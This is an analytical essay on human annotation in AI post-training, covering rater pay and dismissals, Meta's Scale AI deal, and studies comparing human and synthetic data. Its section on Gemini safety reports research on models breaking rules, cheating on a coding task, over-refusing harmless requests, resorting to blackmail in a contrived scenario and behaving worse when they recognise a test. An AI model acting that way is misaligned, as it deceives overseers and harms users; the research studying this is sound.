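Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises the Guardian's September 2025 investigation of this work. Raters with no special expertise had to check answers about subjects such as astrophysics, architecture and medicine. Many faced tight deadlines and guidelines that changed quickly. One rater, whose managers pressed her to work faster, was editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone who had just been diagnosed sitting in a car and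 searching for the information she was editing.

Rachel Sawyer, a generalist rater, told the Guardian that she met distressing material without warning, and that neither her job title nor the job description had mentioned content moderation. She told Fraizer that at one point she received a waiver acknowledging the risk to her mental health. She didn't sign it, and her work stayed the same. Google had written in 2023 that people who rated harmful images received special training, daily time limits and wellbeing support. Sawyer may not have been in that group, but her account suggests that raters did not all get the same protection.

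Fraizer reports that generalists started at $16 an hour and super raters, who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, at $20 or more. Business Standard reports that super raters earned $28 to $32 if GlobalLogic hired them directly and $18 to $22 if they did the same work through subcontractors. This agrees well with Fraizer's report that agency workers earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. A super rater hired through an agency could therefore earn only a little more than a generalist.

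Google's contracts require vendors to pay at least a local living wage. Whether a rater's wage meets that minimum depends on where the rater lives and how Google calculates it, which Google did not explain when it described the policy. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. The survey included workers other than Google's raters, and people with complaints may have been more likely to take part.

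### Organising, dismissals and automation

In January 2025, Levario and other union members sent a survey about pay and conditions to GlobalLogic's roughly 1,800 raters. About two weeks later, the company banned the use of its social channels during working hours. Levario, by then a team's task lead, told Fortune (2025) that people who pushed for better conditions were "intimidated or fired". GlobalLogic dismissed him that February, about four hours after its head of human resources replied to a complaint he had sent to Hitachi.

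By May, the number of raters had fallen to about 1,400. Further cuts followed in late summer. Allwork.Space's *Hundreds Of Google AI Workers Fired As Company Clamps Down On Organizing* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors lost their jobs in at least two rounds in August, while AFP (2025) reports almost 250 dismissals in September, after several workers had complained about unequal pay.

Workers called the dismissals retaliation. The timing of Levario's dismissal supports this in his case, but the larger cuts are harder to interpret because GlobalLogic had been laying off hundreds of people since early 2025. Google responded that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions. At least two workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes, but the board had too few members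 to act when Fraizer wrote about them.

In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. This fear is technically reasonable, because Google had said in 2023 that it was building automatic evaluators to imitate human preferences, and people's ratings are the obvious material for training them. But that Google could use the ratings this way doesn't prove that an automatic rater caused these layoffs.

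### Do these ratings train Gemini?

Google told the Guardian that its quality raters provide feedback from outside the company, and that their ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Its December 2024 statement, printed in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, was almost the same but mentioned only algorithms. Yet Google wrote in its account of the first Gemini models that it used raters' feedback to train the reward model, which then helped train Gemini.

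Both statements can be true if they concern different work. Google also has people compare answers to test its models, and can keep their ratings out of the training data. Those ratings may still influence which version Google releases. The comparisons used for training could have come from other vendors, such as Scale or Turing. Google's phrase "quality raters" fits this reading, because it resembles "search quality rater", the job title of people who judge search results.

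This explains why the workers graded answers, but it explains less well why they rewrote them, since a company needs only a score to measure an answer. Meta trained Llama 3 on answers that annotators had edited. Google could have used GlobalLogic's rewritten answers in the same way, although it might also have kept them as reference answers for tests.

Google's statement could also be true even if the ratings were used in training, depending on what it means by "directly". A rating that trains a reward model affects Gemini only through that model's scores, and Google might call this indirect. But then the statement would be true of most preference data and would be little evidence of whether GlobalLogic's ratings were used in training.

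The raters can't say whether their work trained a model or tested one, because the vendor told them little. One told the Guardian that they had no idea where their work was going or how Google would use it. A rater could write training data one day and test a model the next, on the same kind of screen, without knowing the difference. Only Google, and perhaps GlobalLogic, could say where each rating went.

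### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta's reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention vendors but don't name them. Scale did some work for Meta. The files that TechRepublic describes include labelled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech, with standards for how expressive it should sound. SiliconANGLE reports that Scale and Meta also worked together on Defense Llama, a version for the military. None of this shows who made the 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2.

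In June 2025 Meta announced that it would take a 49% stake in Scale, without voting rights, for $14.3 billion, according to R&D World. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, twice its previous value, and Wang moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Huang and Weinberg report in *Why Meta is Betting Nearly $15 Billion on Alexandr Wang* that Llama had been falling behind competing models, particularly on complex tasks, and that Mark Zuckerberg had increasingly turned to Wang for advice. Meta paid about 16 times Scale's 2024 revenue, so it was probably buying more than annotations, and Wang seems to have been a large part of the reason for the deal.

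Scale's other customers now risked a competitor learning their plans. Five sources told Reuters that Google intended to leave. Google had been spreading its work among more vendors for over a year, and the way these contracts were structured let it leave quickly. Microsoft was also pulling back, and Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave.

OpenAI had started to pull back from Scale months before the Meta deal was announced, although its chief financial officer said just after the announcement that OpenAI would continue to use Scale. Within a week, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI was cutting ties.

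Competing vendors told Reuters they benefited immediately. The head of Handshake, which recruits people with doctorates, said demand had tripled overnight, and the head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue. Both had an interest in sounding successful. Changing vendors can also affect the data, as Meta had found with Llama 2, so moving $200 million worth of work may have changed what Google's models learned.

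Brendan Foody, head of the vendor Mercor, told Reuters that many AI companies now wanted to hire annotators themselves to keep their data secure. Meta appears to have taken this further in 2026 by using existing staff. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, Bansal (2026) reports that Meta moved thousands of employees to AI teams shortly before it cut about 10% of its workforce in May. Some of the employees who were moved say their new work includes labelling data for Meta's AI model. One asked in an internal chat whether they could swap places with someone being laid off.

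Meta also collects its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models, through a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. A recording of someone filling in a spreadsheet, for example, can show a model how to do it, much as a demonstration written for training would. More than 1,600 workers signed a petition against the programme. Meta did not respond to Bansal's request for comment, and her reporting doesn't establish how much of this data, if any, has gone into a finished model.

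### How working conditions can enter the data

The workers' complaints suggest specific ways the data could be flawed. However, none of these reports compares models trained on data collected under different conditions, and better pay or a longer deadline does not guarantee a better answer.

Some vendors give each task an estimated time. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than half of the workers who had such estimates felt the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. This finding reflects workers' opinions, and the survey's summary gives no error rates.

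Rushing annotators can make their comparisons less reliable. If careful annotators choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, but a quarter of all comparisons come from people too rushed to do more than guess, the better answer wins only 72.5% of comparisons. A reward model can still learn which answer people prefer, but the developer needs roughly twice as many comparisons to be equally sure. A vendor that saves money by shortening tasks may therefore increase its customer's costs.

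**Work outside an annotator's expertise.** GlobalLogic used to tell raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Engadget described new instructions, first reported by TechCrunch, not to skip such prompts but to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. Raters could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a consent form. One contractor asked if skipping wasn't meant to pass the task to someone better.

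Google replied that raters also judge style and format, which often need no special knowledge. This is a fair defence if Google separates judgements of style from judgements of fact and uses the raters' notes, but not if it combines both judgements into a single verdict about which answer is better.

In the bread example, suppose that 20% of raters know why bread goes stale and choose the correct explanation about starch. If the others guess at random, the correct answer still wins 60% of comparisons. But if 70% of the others prefer the dry-air explanation because it is short and sounds right, the correct answer wins only 44%. The reward model learns to score the false answer higher, and more comparisons from the same raters reinforce the error. Mistakes that many raters share are therefore more harmful than random guesses by rushed workers.

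In the same survey, 87% of workers reported regularly receiving tasks without adequate training. Only 30% received pay while they waited for work, which gives people a good reason to accept a task they don't understand.

Annotators can disagree because the rules are unclear or have changed. If guidelines favour thorough answers one week and short ones the next, two annotators can follow them perfectly and make opposite choices about the same pair of answers. A reward model trained on both choices, without information about which rules applied, will learn a preference somewhere between the two. Meta saw similar inconsistencies in its vendors' safety data for Llama 3.

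Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to be 97% accurate but forbade them from asking each other too many questions, even though discussion can often clear up an ambiguous rule. Accuracy presumably means agreement with an answer that GlobalLogic considered correct, so a high target may teach people to predict what a reviewer wants. This would make the labels more consistent without making them more sensible.

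According to documents published by Inc, contractors flooded Bulba Experts with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former workers said that nobody verified the required degrees, that many spammers were paid, and that some whom Scale had caught returned by disguising their location. One recalled the allocations team adding 800 spammers to a single team. A Scale spokesperson said that the story contained many inaccuracies and that safeguards removed spam before customers received anything. The documents don't show how much of the spam reached Google.

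Training on model-written text isn't necessarily harmful, and Meta deliberately fine-tuned Llama 3 mostly on answers written by models. But a developer that orders synthetic data knows which model produced it and can filter out that model's typical faults. If an annotator secretly pastes in a chatbot's answer, the developer pays for human knowledge and may instead get errors from another company's model, labelled as human work.

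Annotators can also ask a chatbot which of two answers is better. The recorded preference is then the chatbot's, which may be quite different from the annotator's own, as GPT-4's preferences were from those of Meta's Llama 2 annotators. Reviewers can't check for this by looking for a chatbot's style, because a comparison contains no text from the annotator.

For written work, Scale advised supervisors to use ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text from ChatGPT. When most annotators are honest, even a fairly good detector can flag more human answers than chatbot answers. If annotators used a chatbot for 10 of every 100 answers, and the detector flagged 8 of those along with 9 of the 90 human answers, then 9 of the 17 flagged answers would be human. TechRepublic reports that Scale kept lists of contractors with labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating", in documents that anyone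 could open. If supervisors relied on a detector with similar error rates, some of the contractors labeled "cheating" had probably written their answers themselves.

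## How large was the human part, and how small could it have been?

Post-training is commonly described as using a small amount of human data to produce a much larger body of synthetic data. The main public evidence for this description is still developers' counts of human examples, which give a specialist's careful judgement and a rushed rater's guess equal weight. For Llama 2, only the number of written answers was small. Meta also collected 1.4 million comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration its vendors' annotators wrote, and making that many comparisons takes a great deal of work.

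### What Meta's model cards count

Meta publishes each release with a model card, which briefly describes the model's training and test results. The cards *Llama 2 7b* and *Llama 3.1 8B*, and the card for the first Llama 3 models, each give one total for the fine-tuning data used in addition to public instruction datasets.

| Release | Human-annotated examples | Synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
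| Llama 2, July 2023 | over 1 million | not given |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | over 10 million | not given |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | not given | over 25 million |

Meta's totals of 25 million synthetic examples and 10 million human ones belong to different releases, so dividing them doesn't show that Meta used two and a half synthetic examples for each human one. The July card gives no human total, although Meta's annotators worked through six rounds for those models. Meta doesn't say how many of the 10 million examples it reused.

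The human and synthetic counts probably also use different units. Annotators wrote only 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2, so nearly all of the "over one million" examples on its model card must be comparisons. If Meta counted the same way for Llama 3, most of its 10 million human examples are also comparisons, while a synthetic example is more likely to be a conversation for the model to imitate. Meta also split Llama 3 conversations into one comparison per turn. With an average of 3.8 turns per conversation, 10 million comparisons would come from about 2.6 million conversations.

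Some examples, such as a model's answer to an annotator's prompt, could be counted as either human or synthetic. The July card also leaves open whether the 25 million are all the examples models generated or only those that passed Meta's filters.

### Counting tokens and dollars

Measured in text, people's largest contribution to Llama 2 was the prompts that annotators wrote for comparisons. These averaged about 31 tokens, or 45 million tokens in all. Meta didn't publish the length of the demonstrations, but if they were as long as the average model answer in the comparisons, they came to about 6 million tokens, a seventh as much text as the prompts. Models wrote the answers that annotators compared, which came to more than 660 million tokens.

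The judgements contain very little data. For each one, an annotator chose one of two answers and one of four grades, which makes eight possible outcomes, or three bits. All 1.4 million judgements would fit in about half a megabyte, roughly the size of a novel in plain text. But Meta used them to train the reward models that selected Llama 2's later training answers, so their size is a poor guide to their influence.

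Cost is harder to measure because neither company publishes what it paid. The table prices Llama 2's 1,418,091 comparisons at several published rates.

| Price per comparison | Basis | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | AI feedback, upper estimate | $14,000 |
| $1.30 | estimate from crowdworkers' pay in an earlier project | $1.8 million |
| $5 | Lambert's lower figure for human data | $7.1 million |
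| $20 | Lambert's upper figure for human data | $28.4 million |

Lambert's prices and the price for AI feedback come from Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025). His estimates for Llama 2 have varied within this range. In July 2023 he put the preference data at about $25 million, then wrote that he had been off by a factor of two because he had priced prompts instead of comparisons. His corrected text gives "$8million+" in one place but still gives $25 million in another.

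By 2025 he guessed that all of Llama 2's post-training had cost $10 million to $20 million, and Llama 3.1's more than $50 million. These totals include staff as well as data. For Llama 3.1 he assumed a team of about 200 people and an amount of preference data similar to Llama 2's, and he warned that the true figure could be much higher.

That second assumption fits poorly with Meta's claim of 10 million human-annotated examples. At $5 each, they would have cost $50 million, excluding researchers' pay. Perhaps many of the examples were cheap labels, or Meta counted old data again, or Lambert's estimate is too low. The model card doesn't give enough detail to tell.

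In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that the revenue of major data-labelling companies in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of computing for the final training runs of leading models. The comparison favours their conclusion because the revenue covers everything those companies sold, while the computing costs leave out hardware purchases and all the research before the final run. Their list of models includes Llama 3.1 405B but no Gemini model, and the industry-wide ratio can't be applied to Meta or Google.

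Zhu and Kang also describe SkyRL-SQL, a model trained to write database queries, which needed only 600 annotated problems and $360 of computing. They put the cost of the annotations at $60,000, assuming $100 each. Even at a tenth of that price, the data would cost about 17 times as much as the computing, so a small number of human examples can still account for most of the cost of training.

To learn what human data does for a model, researchers have to change the amount of data and retrain the model. Google's comparison of Gemini with and without human feedback came close, but it didn't vary the amount. The best evidence comes from experiments on smaller models.

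### A thousand demonstrations

In 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities tested how few demonstrations a model needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a first-generation LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference comparisons. Human evaluators rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The researchers argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

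Most of the 1,000 examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote about 200 themselves. The human part was small partly because people online had already written good answers for other reasons. People rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%.

Later work suggested that the claim held only for style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Scores in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning kept improving as the datasets grew. In mathematics, the models learned how an answer should look from a handful of examples, but needed many more to get the answers right.

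This result agrees with what Meta found for Llama 2, whose annotators soon had little left to teach it about ordinary conversation, but it stayed weak at code. The result doesn't show that people had to write the additional examples.

### Replacing human examples step by step

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested whether synthetic examples could replace human ones. They used eight datasets in which a model either checks a claim against a text or answers a question about it. GPT-3.5 wrote synthetic examples based on the same texts. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on training sets of a fixed size, replacing more and more of the human examples with synthetic ones.

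On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until 90% of the examples were synthetic. Replacing the last 10% of the human examples often reduced performance more than replacing the first 90%. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones reliably gave better results than including none.

The researchers also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the benefit of 200 human ones. Dividing that number by 200 gives the break-even price of one human example, measured in synthetic examples. Human examples are more cost-effective when they cost less than this.

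| Dataset | Synthetic examples that match 200 human ones (median) | Break-even price of a human example, in synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |

These numbers are very uncertain. Performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic data, so each further gain required multiplying the data. If doubling the dataset adds half a point, a two-point gain takes 16 times as much data, and a three-point gain takes 64 times as much. A small error in measuring the benefit of human data therefore becomes a huge error in the number of synthetic examples. Ashok and May warn against taking the largest values literally. (They give a break-even ratio of 73 for WANLI, but their sentence has the two prices the wrong way round.)

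Even the "purely synthetic" sets depended partly on people, because GPT-3.5 was given human examples in its instructions before it generated new ones. People had also written the test questions, which could have favoured models trained on human writing. To check this, the researchers tested some models on datasets that hadn't been used to train them, and human data still helped.

### Spending the same money on people or models

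Synthetic examples cost much less than human ones, so comparing equal numbers of each may understate what synthetic data offers for the same money. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared equal budgets instead. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, on preference data for giving helpful answers and for summarising posts. They trained each model with SFT on the preferred answers, then with DPO.

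The researchers priced a human comparison at $1.30 and a synthetic one at 1 cent for helpfulness or 2 cents for summaries. At those prices, $100 bought 76 human comparisons or almost 10,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness. They then used another model to judge how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers.

Synthetic data was at least as good as human data at every budget up to $1,000, and brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. On helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, when two of the three models did better than they had with any amount of synthetic data. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data.

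A small amount of human data could even make a model worse. Qwen 2.5 7B won 41% of its comparisons on summaries before any of this training, but only 20% after training on 230 human examples. It needed about 6,000 to recover. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set can disturb a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. LIMA succeeded with 1,000 examples, but its model was much larger and its researchers had chosen the examples with unusual care.

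The source of the human data also mattered. One dataset used votes on Reddit comments as a measure of preference, and training on it made all three models' answers less helpful. Training on another, in which annotators compared assistants' answers under explicit guidelines, kept improving the models as the budget grew.

Even without people, almost all the money for synthetic data went on judging which answer was better. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost about $16, while having a model compare the answers cost $1,053, because it judged each pair 32 times.

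There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The models that wrote and judged the synthetic data had already been through post-training, so the price of 1 or 2 cents leaves out the human work that earlier developers had paid for. And the results were scored by a model, which may favour answers in the style of other models. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task by hand. On helpfulness, they agreed with the model 72% and 76% of the time, and with each other 80%. This is reassuring, but the check was small.

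Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of data within the $13,000 budget, but it didn't help. For summaries, spending 99% of the budget on people gave a mixture of 9,900 human examples and about 6,700 synthetic ones. Llama 3.1 8B won 52% to 56% of its comparisons when trained on the various mixtures, less than when trained on 10,000 human examples alone.

This seems to contradict Ashok and May, who found that a few human examples improved a synthetic dataset. But their human and synthetic examples had the same format and came from the same texts, whereas Banerjee and colleagues combined data from quite different sources. A mixture may help only when both parts teach the same task in the same way, though neither experiment tests this directly.

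### Sending people only the doubtful comparisons

Another way to reduce human work is to choose which comparisons people make. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a procedure that works like this:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair of answers, following written criteria.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, they check how much higher the reward model scores the labelled winner than the loser. A large gap means that the label fits the general pattern.
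4. If the reward model strongly prefers the labelled loser, they reverse the label. People judge the doubtful pairs near these.
5. The researchers train a new reward model on the corrected pairs and the ones with large gaps, then repeat the process.

On two public datasets, this approach was as accurate as having people label everything, with 6% to 7% of the human work. Models trained with DPO on the resulting data did better than models trained on the fully human labels. Xu and colleagues credit their selection of the data, which is plausible given how noisy human comparisons are.

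The procedure can miss mistakes that the language model makes consistently. Suppose the model prefers the dry-air explanation of stale bread whenever it appears. The reward model learns the same preference, so the gap is large and the pair looks too easy to need human review. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the apparently easy pairs, but it is less than 0.1% of the data. This check could reveal a general misunderstanding of the task, but it would probably miss an error specific to bread.

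For Llama 2, 6% to 7% of the comparisons would have been 85,000 to 99,000. Meta probably couldn't have managed with so few. GPT-4 agreed with Meta's annotators on only about 58% of test pairs, so the first set of labels would have been poor. Many of the later pairs were close calls, and a reward model would have had trouble separating the doubtful comparisons from the rest.

### When training on model output makes a model worse

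When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare kinds of answer can disappear, and later models then can't learn them. Suppose that 1% of answers in the original data rhyme. Each new model trains on 200 answers from the previous one and reproduces their mix exactly, and nobody selects the best answers. The chance that none of the first 200 answers rhymes is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. The chance that rhymes have disappeared is a little over half by the fifth model and about 70% by the tenth.

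Averaged over many such chains of models, the share of rhymes stays at 1%, because rhymes become more common in the chains where they survive. But a developer has only one chain, and rhymes may disappear from it. Larger samples slow this loss but don't stop it.

Fresh human data can bring back a lost skill. If people write 50 of the 200 answers in each round, there is a 40% chance every round that at least one of those 50 rhymes. Keeping some of the original data also helps. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text from its predecessor. The model got clearly worse when they used none of the original text in later generations, but only slightly worse when they kept a tenth of it.

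Lambert argued in Interconnects that fears of such a collapse are overblown because it happens only in contrived settings where developers throw away the original data. That is his opinion, not an experimental result, but it fits these findings. It also fits Llama 2, which got worse at rhyming when Meta trained a version only on its predecessor's answers, and recovered when Meta added older answers back.

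An outside check works differently, since it changes which answers become more common. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 405-billion-parameter model did not benefit from its own unchecked output but did learn from code that Meta had run. A bad check can make wrong answers more common. Suppose half of a model's answers about bread wrongly blame dry air, and a grader accepts 60% of those and 40% of the correct ones. Each round multiplies the odds of the wrong explanation by 1.5, and after five rounds it makes up 88% of the answers. More rounds increase that share, and fresh comparisons help only if the new annotators know the correct explanation.

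A model can also get worse within a single round. When Banerjee and colleagues increased the synthetic helpfulness data for Olmo 3 7B from $400 to $1,000 worth, its win rate fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. All the data came from one small model and one judge, so the additional examples probably taught it little new.

### What applies to Llama and Gemini

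The experiments match Meta's experience most closely on demonstrations. A modest number of good demonstrations is enough to teach a conversational style, and models can write most of the rest. Lambert writes that synthetic answers have largely replaced human ones for SFT, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Llama 3 began with answers from Llama 2, but Llama 2 had learned from answers that people had written.

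Lambert considers the evidence mixed on whether synthetic comparisons can replace human ones. Academic studies find that synthetic preference data works about as well as human data, yet leading developers still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Both can be right, because a researcher training a model with 8 billion parameters can use a much stronger model as the judge, while a company training the strongest model available can't, unless it relies on a competitor's model.

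Meta also collected almost 120 times as many comparisons for Llama 2 as the 12,000 in the largest set of human data that Banerjee and colleagues used. Synthetic data's clear advantage at a budget of $400 is useful to a small laboratory but is little evidence about a company spending millions. On helpfulness, human data was still improving the models at the largest budget tested, and Meta's reward models were still improving too when it had used all its comparisons.

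Thresholds such as 125 human examples or 6% of comparisons depend on the task, the model and the quality of the first labels, and none of them gives a minimum for Llama or Gemini. Google hasn't published how much human data it used to train Gemini, so there is no starting figure to reduce.

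## How much does the human data still shape the finished model?

Human data can influence a finished model in three ways. Prompts determine which situations the model is trained on. Demonstrations, used early in post-training, show it how to behave in those situations. Comparisons determine which of its later answers the developer keeps or rewards. Researchers can't tell how much each kind of data matters from its amount, so they change one part of the training and look for differences in the result.

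### What Google found when it left out reinforcement learning

For Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Josh Engels and three colleagues tested how much of Gemini's safety-related behaviour is already present after SFT. They fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data, then compared these SFT-only models with the released ones, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

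| Test | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| ODCV, a published benchmark for AI agents | how often the model broke rules to reach a target |
| Dilemmas adapted from Petri, an automated auditing tool | how often it made the wrong decision, and how often it showed awareness of being tested |
| Safety prompts | how often it refused harmless requests or gave unsafe answers to harmful ones |
| A programming task timed by a script the model could not edit | how often it cheated |
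| 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio | how often its reasoning or answers showed various unwanted behaviours |

The SFT-only and released models got "remarkably similar" results across these tests, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and they plan to focus their own interventions on SFT. They also warned against applying the finding to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

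The experiment is good evidence that SFT is enough to produce these properties in a pretrained Gemini. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning changed nothing, because AI graders did much of the judging and noisy grading can hide a difference. Google DeepMind notes that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. For example, if a grader wrongly flags 1% of answers, and the true rate of some behaviour is 0.1% in one model and 0.2% in the other, the grader would flag about 550 of 50,000 answers from the first model and 600 of 50,000 from the second. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the models would look alike even though one shows the behaviour twice as often.

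Readers raised other objections in the comments. One asked whether "SFT" meant only training on ordinary instruction datasets, or every stage in which the model imitates given text. The broader meaning would include training a model on answers it wrote under a hidden instruction, as Meta did for Llama 2. Another asked whether the data and settings were the same as for the released models. The post says the researchers used "the Gemini mixture" but doesn't describe what it contains.

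A third commenter suggested that Google may be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety. If so, the result would reflect Google's methods rather than the limits of reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the researchers' warning about other models. The commenter also thought the audits might miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes.

Google's other work gives some support to the worry about audits. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Gemini can behave worse when it recognises an evaluation, because it treats the exercise as a test of strategy. The user prompts partly avoid this problem because they came from real use. But a sample of ordinary requests may contain few of the long, tool-based tasks where reinforcement learning could matter most.

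Pretraining can also shape the finished model's behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in the pretraining data influences a model's later behavior, and that post-training weakens this influence without removing it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that earlier experiments of this kind had not tested whether such effects survive the reasoning training used for the most capable models.

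### Why SFT data is not the same as human data

Google's study doesn't disclose who wrote the answers in the SFT data, so its result can't show that human demonstrations determine how Gemini behaves. A companion post discusses filtering "rollouts" (model-generated answers) out of that data, so models presumably wrote at least some of the answers.

Human comparisons can still influence a model trained without reinforcement learning. For Llama 3, a reward model trained on annotators' choices selected many of the SFT answers. If Google did something similar, its annotators' choices would have shaped even the SFT-only Gemini. The same would be true if the model that wrote the answers had learned from human feedback.

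To support a claim about people, the study would need to disclose:

1. the share of SFT answers that people wrote, edited or merely approved;
2. which models wrote the rest, and whether they had learned from human comparisons;
3. whether people, a reward model or an AI grader selected the answers;
4. how Gemini behaves after training on the same prompts with model-written answers in place of the human ones.

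The first three would show where people took part, but only the fourth would show what difference their answers made. If Gemini behaved the same without those answers, their wording would matter little for the properties tested, although people might still have supplied the prompts.

### Replacing answers worked better than removing them

If SFT causes an unwanted behaviour, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* investigates why this often works badly. The researchers studied three traits of Gemini after SFT:

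- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that it is really 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year.
- **Blackmail:** the model resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.
- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of answers to them, all written by AI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one set. The fourth was Olmo's original set, which two other models had written.

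Date confusion and blackmail appeared when Flash was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not when it was trained on Olmo's answers to the same prompts, so the answers must have made the difference. Negative emotion, however, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, and it hardly mattered which model wrote the answers. This is consistent with prompts having their own influence, though the researchers also found signs that pretraining contributed.

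The researchers then changed only some of the answers. In 734 of the 10,000 examples, an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce date confusion. Doing the opposite removed it. But when they dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, date confusion stayed almost the same. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 examples that involved role play.

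The remaining answers may still contain milder forms of the behaviour, or suggest the same kind of character, and the model may infer the missing behaviour from them. A replacement answer shows it a different way to respond. The researchers don't know which explanation is right. They tested only one pretrained model on a small dataset. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post found in a quick test that Google's Gemma models doubted the date only slightly more than Alibaba's Qwen.

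The result still suggests that human demonstrations could be worth their cost when several hundred are enough. At ten minutes each, annotators could answer 734 prompts in about 120 hours, though no one has tested whether their answers would work as well as Olmo's.

### What comparisons change

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of smaller models, also found that SFT had more influence than later training. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and asked them 550 questions about contested subjects, such as immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

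Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, the probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama gave a neutral answer rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, that probability rose by 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the training data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In these datasets too, models had written the answers, although people had typed WildChat's prompts.

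The researchers then trained the models on two public sets of preference comparisons, using PPO, DPO and a related method called SimPO. They call the effect minimal, which slightly understates it. In one set of results, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. But most changes were smaller, probably because the comparisons contained little information about values. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style.

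To test this explanation, the researchers had a model write supportive and opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. When they labelled the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53. PPO, which penalises movement away from the SFT model, left it unchanged. When they reversed every label, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, and PPO again had almost no effect.

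Comparisons can change a model's values, but only if the paired answers express different values and the training method lets the model change enough. In ordinary preference data, the answers differ mostly in style, so the model is most likely to learn style from them.

### How selection magnifies a shared taste

If annotators slightly favour long answers, a reward model trained on their choices can turn this into a strong preference when it selects new answers.

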